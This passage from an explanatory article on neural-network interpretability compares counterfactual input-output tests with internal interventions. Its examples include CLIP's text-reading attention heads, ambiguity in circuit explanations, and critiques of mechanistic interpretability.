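A researcher might wrongly believe that the one-sided network works like the overlap circuit. With a base of $(1, 0)$ and a source of $(1, 1)$, the overlap circuit's second unit changes from 0 to 1 and its answer from 1 to 0. The one-sided network's second unit is 0 for both inputs, so its answer stays at 1. The outputs agree in 10 of the 16 pairs of base and source, an accuracy of 62.5%. They always agree in the four pairs where base and source are identical, because those tests compare only inputs and outputs.

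Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that receives two pairs of shapes and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. For two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, the answer is "false". Replacing the values of the hidden units for the second pair with their values from an input that ends with two triangles changes the answer to "true", as expected if those units record whether the second pair matches. Geiger and colleagues set this network's weights by hand. In a network that has learned the task, a step may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first have to find a suitable combination of them.

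### How CLIP reads words in a picture

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses such interventions to study a real image classifier, CLIP, which matches pictures to class names. Writing the name of another object on a photograph often makes CLIP choose that object. The altered photograph is a counterfactual showing that writing can change the classification, and the study looked for the parts of the network that let this happen.

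The versions of CLIP they studied divide a picture into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. The model makes its final classification from one additional list, called the summary. Components called attention heads copy information between these lists. Each head divides its attention among the patches and the summary, and copies more from those that get a larger share.

Hufe and colleagues first trained simple classifiers to identify the object and the written word from the summary after each layer. Information about the object built up gradually. The word was hard to identify in the early layers but much easier in the second half of the network, and by the end the classifiers could identify it with more than 99% accuracy. These results show where the information is present, but not that CLIP uses it.

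They next added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention fell there. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored clearly higher than the rest. In the smallest model, the head with the highest score also became more active for some ordinary photographs, and these contained incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags.

To test whether these heads caused the errors, Hufe and colleagues changed how the heads' attention was distributed. Shifting attention from the patches to the summary itself reduced the written word's influence on the classification, and the opposite shift increased it. Finally, they silenced heads one by one, starting with the highest score, by setting each head's contribution to the summary to zero. They kept a head silent only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words, and they stopped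 before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point.

Silencing at most 10.1% of the attention heads, without retraining, raised accuracy on ImageNet pictures with added words by 17 to 22 points, depending on model size. Accuracy on the same kinds of picture without added words changed by less than 0.7 points. In a skin-lesion classifier based on CLIP, misleading words had reduced accuracy by up to 22%, and silencing heads raised accuracy on pictures with such words by up to 19.3%.

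Hufe and colleagues chose the heads by whether silencing them helped, so an improvement on the pictures used for that choice would be weak evidence. Better evidence is that accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points on three other collections, which have real rather than computer-added writing. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) later found further support in *Seeing Through Circuits*, where they traced the connections that carry written words through CLIP and suppressed the signal along them. The share of successful attacks with large text fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing the signal along random sets of connections of the same size did not have this effect.

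The explanation identifies the heads that pass written words to the summary, but it doesn't show how CLIP recognises letters or tells a dog from a cat. The repair is also limited, because the words remain in the patches, which some larger systems built on CLIP use directly.

### If the answers agree, why does the computation matter?

Someone who knows a network's complete rule doesn't need to examine its hidden units to predict how it will classify images. The overlap and one-sided networks are interchangeable for that purpose.

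But nobody knows the complete rule of a real image classifier. With 256 brightness levels per value, there are about $10^{473{,}479}$ possible colour images of 256 by 256 pixels, so two networks can only ever be known to agree on a tiny sample. Building the two circuits from ReLUs shows what the sample can hide:

$$f_{\text{overlap}} = a + b - 2\max(0,\; a+b-1)$$

$$f_{\text{one-sided}} = \max(0,\; a-b) + \max(0,\; b-a)$$

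Both formulas give the right answer when each feature is fully present or fully absent. If both features are present at half strength, like two faint watermarks, the overlap network gives 1 and the one-sided network gives 0. Someone who knew the circuits could predict this disagreement, but an edited photograph could reveal it only if someone thought to test half-strength features.

The computation also matters to anyone who wants to change the classifier. Suppose an engineer decides that photographs with both features should get the answer 1 as well, and retrains only the final step. The overlap network can learn this by ignoring $h_2$. The one-sided network can't, because its hidden units are both 0 whether a photograph has both features or neither. The final step therefore has to give these photographs the same answer, and the engineer would have to retrain earlier parts of the network.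 The two networks had the same counterfactuals before the retraining, so the engineer could not have used counterfactuals to predict this difference.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, found a related problem in trained classifiers. They paired pictures with copies that lacked a misleading cue, such as the water behind a bird. At one layer at a time, they replaced the hidden values at the cue's location with those from the copy. They then calculated how much of the cue's effect this removed:

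$$W_l = \frac{z(x) - z_l}{z(x) - z(x_{\text{no cue}})}$$

Here $z(x)$ is the original score for the predicted class, $z(x_{\text{no cue}})$ is the copy's score for that class, and $z_l$ is the score after the replacement at layer $l$. If the score is 5 with the cue and 2 without it, a replacement that lowers it to 2.3 removes 90% of the cue's effect. At a later layer, the same replacement might lower the score only to 4.7, removing 10%, because the cue's influence has spread to other parts of the network.

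In 86–93% of the pairs, the share removed fell to a low level and stayed there, typically from a point 57–66% of the way through the network. On the group of pictures where the classifier was least accurate, the best correction before this point gave 6 to 9 points higher accuracy than the best one after it. A counterfactual shows the total effect of removing the water, which is the same whichever layer the engineer then tries to correct.

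Some classifiers can be repaired without knowing their internal computation. Bender and colleagues removed shortcuts by retraining classifiers on counterfactuals, without working out which hidden units encoded the shortcuts. Knowing the computation is most useful when someone wants to change one part of a network without changing the rest.

### Several internal explanations can fit

Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units on the "exactly one" rule and used interchange interventions to test whether it worked like the overlap circuit or the one-sided circuit. (Their overlap circuit used "not both" in place of "both", which carries the same information.) The network matched both perfectly, and there were 159 perfect ways to map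 its units to the steps of one circuit or the other.

They also worked in the opposite direction, first looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone. They found 85. On average, each could be consistently interpreted as a set of logic gates in 536 ways, for a total of 45,543 interpretations.

Each intervention still has a clear result, since setting a particular unit to 0 either changes the answer or doesn't, and anyone can repeat the experiment. The uncertainty comes from summarising many such results as an algorithm. The networks with only two hidden units leave little room for ambiguity, but six units allow many more combinations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number but did not eliminate the ambiguity.

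These networks were tiny, and nobody can list every explanation of a large one. But Méloux and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a classifier of handwritten 0s and 1s, where 3,209 different sets of connections in the last few layers could each do the work of those layers. Żukowska and colleagues found a milder version in large image models. They searched for the connections a model needs to recognise a class, and on one model fewer than 10% were enough for nearly perfect accuracy. But when they repeated the search with different pictures of the same class, the two sets shared only 60–80% of the connections that appeared in either. They think the model contains several overlapping pathways that can do the same job.

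Whether a network's units match an algorithm's steps also depends on which mappings researchers allow between them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any mapping is allowed, however complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions every network matches every algorithm. In one experiment, they found a perfect match between an algorithm for a grammar task and language models with random, untrained weights, which can't do the task. A complicated mapping can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Allowing only simple mappings avoids this, but the explanation then depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

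Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. Any explanation that identifies the right heads is good enough for stopping CLIP from reading words. But if two conflicting explanations pass every test, we still don't know which algorithm the network uses.

### Doubts about the whole programme

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott reject the search for detailed mechanisms. They compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. They doubt that a paragraph could explain the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights fill terabytes. If a paragraph could, a far smaller model should be able to do the same work. A short explanation would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

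They add that years of research had produced almost nothing of lasting value. One of their examples is the sparse autoencoder, the technique behind DiDAE's feature dictionary. Google DeepMind made its work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

The argument about compression is hard to dismiss. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that their field depends on the conjecture that networks that generalise well do so with algorithms people can understand, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The CLIP study explains one pathway and leaves most of the network unexplained, so it doesn't settle this. But it is a good counterexample to Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim, published three months earlier, that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent".

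Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) answer the comparison with weather in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* by pointing out that mechanisms exist at many levels. Biologists study molecules, cells, organs and ecosystems, and none of these is the only correct level. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons and altering these patterns to change what a model does. This also involves intervening inside the network, so their objection is to the level of detail and doesn't support the idea that inputs and outputs are enough.

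### Limits that counterfactuals share with internal explanations

Methods that compare inputs with outputs, such as counterfactuals, cannot in principle distinguish the overlap network from the one-sided network, even with more images, better generators and more careful viewers. Methods that look inside the network don't have this limitation, but they have equivalents of most of the other weaknesses.

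One difficulty is redundancy. If two attention heads do the same job, silencing one may not change the output, just as removing only the snow from an image doesn't change the label when pointed ears are enough for "wolf".

The result of an internal experiment also depends on what replaces the hidden value being removed, just as the result of an image edit depends on what replaces the snow. A researcher can use zero, an average or the value from another image. Żukowska and colleagues took their replacement values from pictures in which an image generator had painted over the main object but kept the background. Connections that carry only the background have almost the same values in both pictures, so the search tends to leave them out. A classifier that recognised boats by the water around them could therefore appear to depend on the boat.

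Both kinds of experiment cover only the images tested. Żukowska and colleagues used 128 photographs per class, so they could have missed a pathway that matters only for an unusual photograph.

Some methods for making counterfactuals have the practical advantage of needing only the classifier's outputs. They can be used even when a company lets outsiders submit images but keeps its network secret, which rules out experiments on hidden units. Counterfactuals can also test explanations based on a network's internals. Williams and colleagues stress that behaviour limits which mechanisms are possible, even though it can't identify the right one. For example, a single photograph with both features is enough to refute the proposal that the two-feature classifier computes "a or b".
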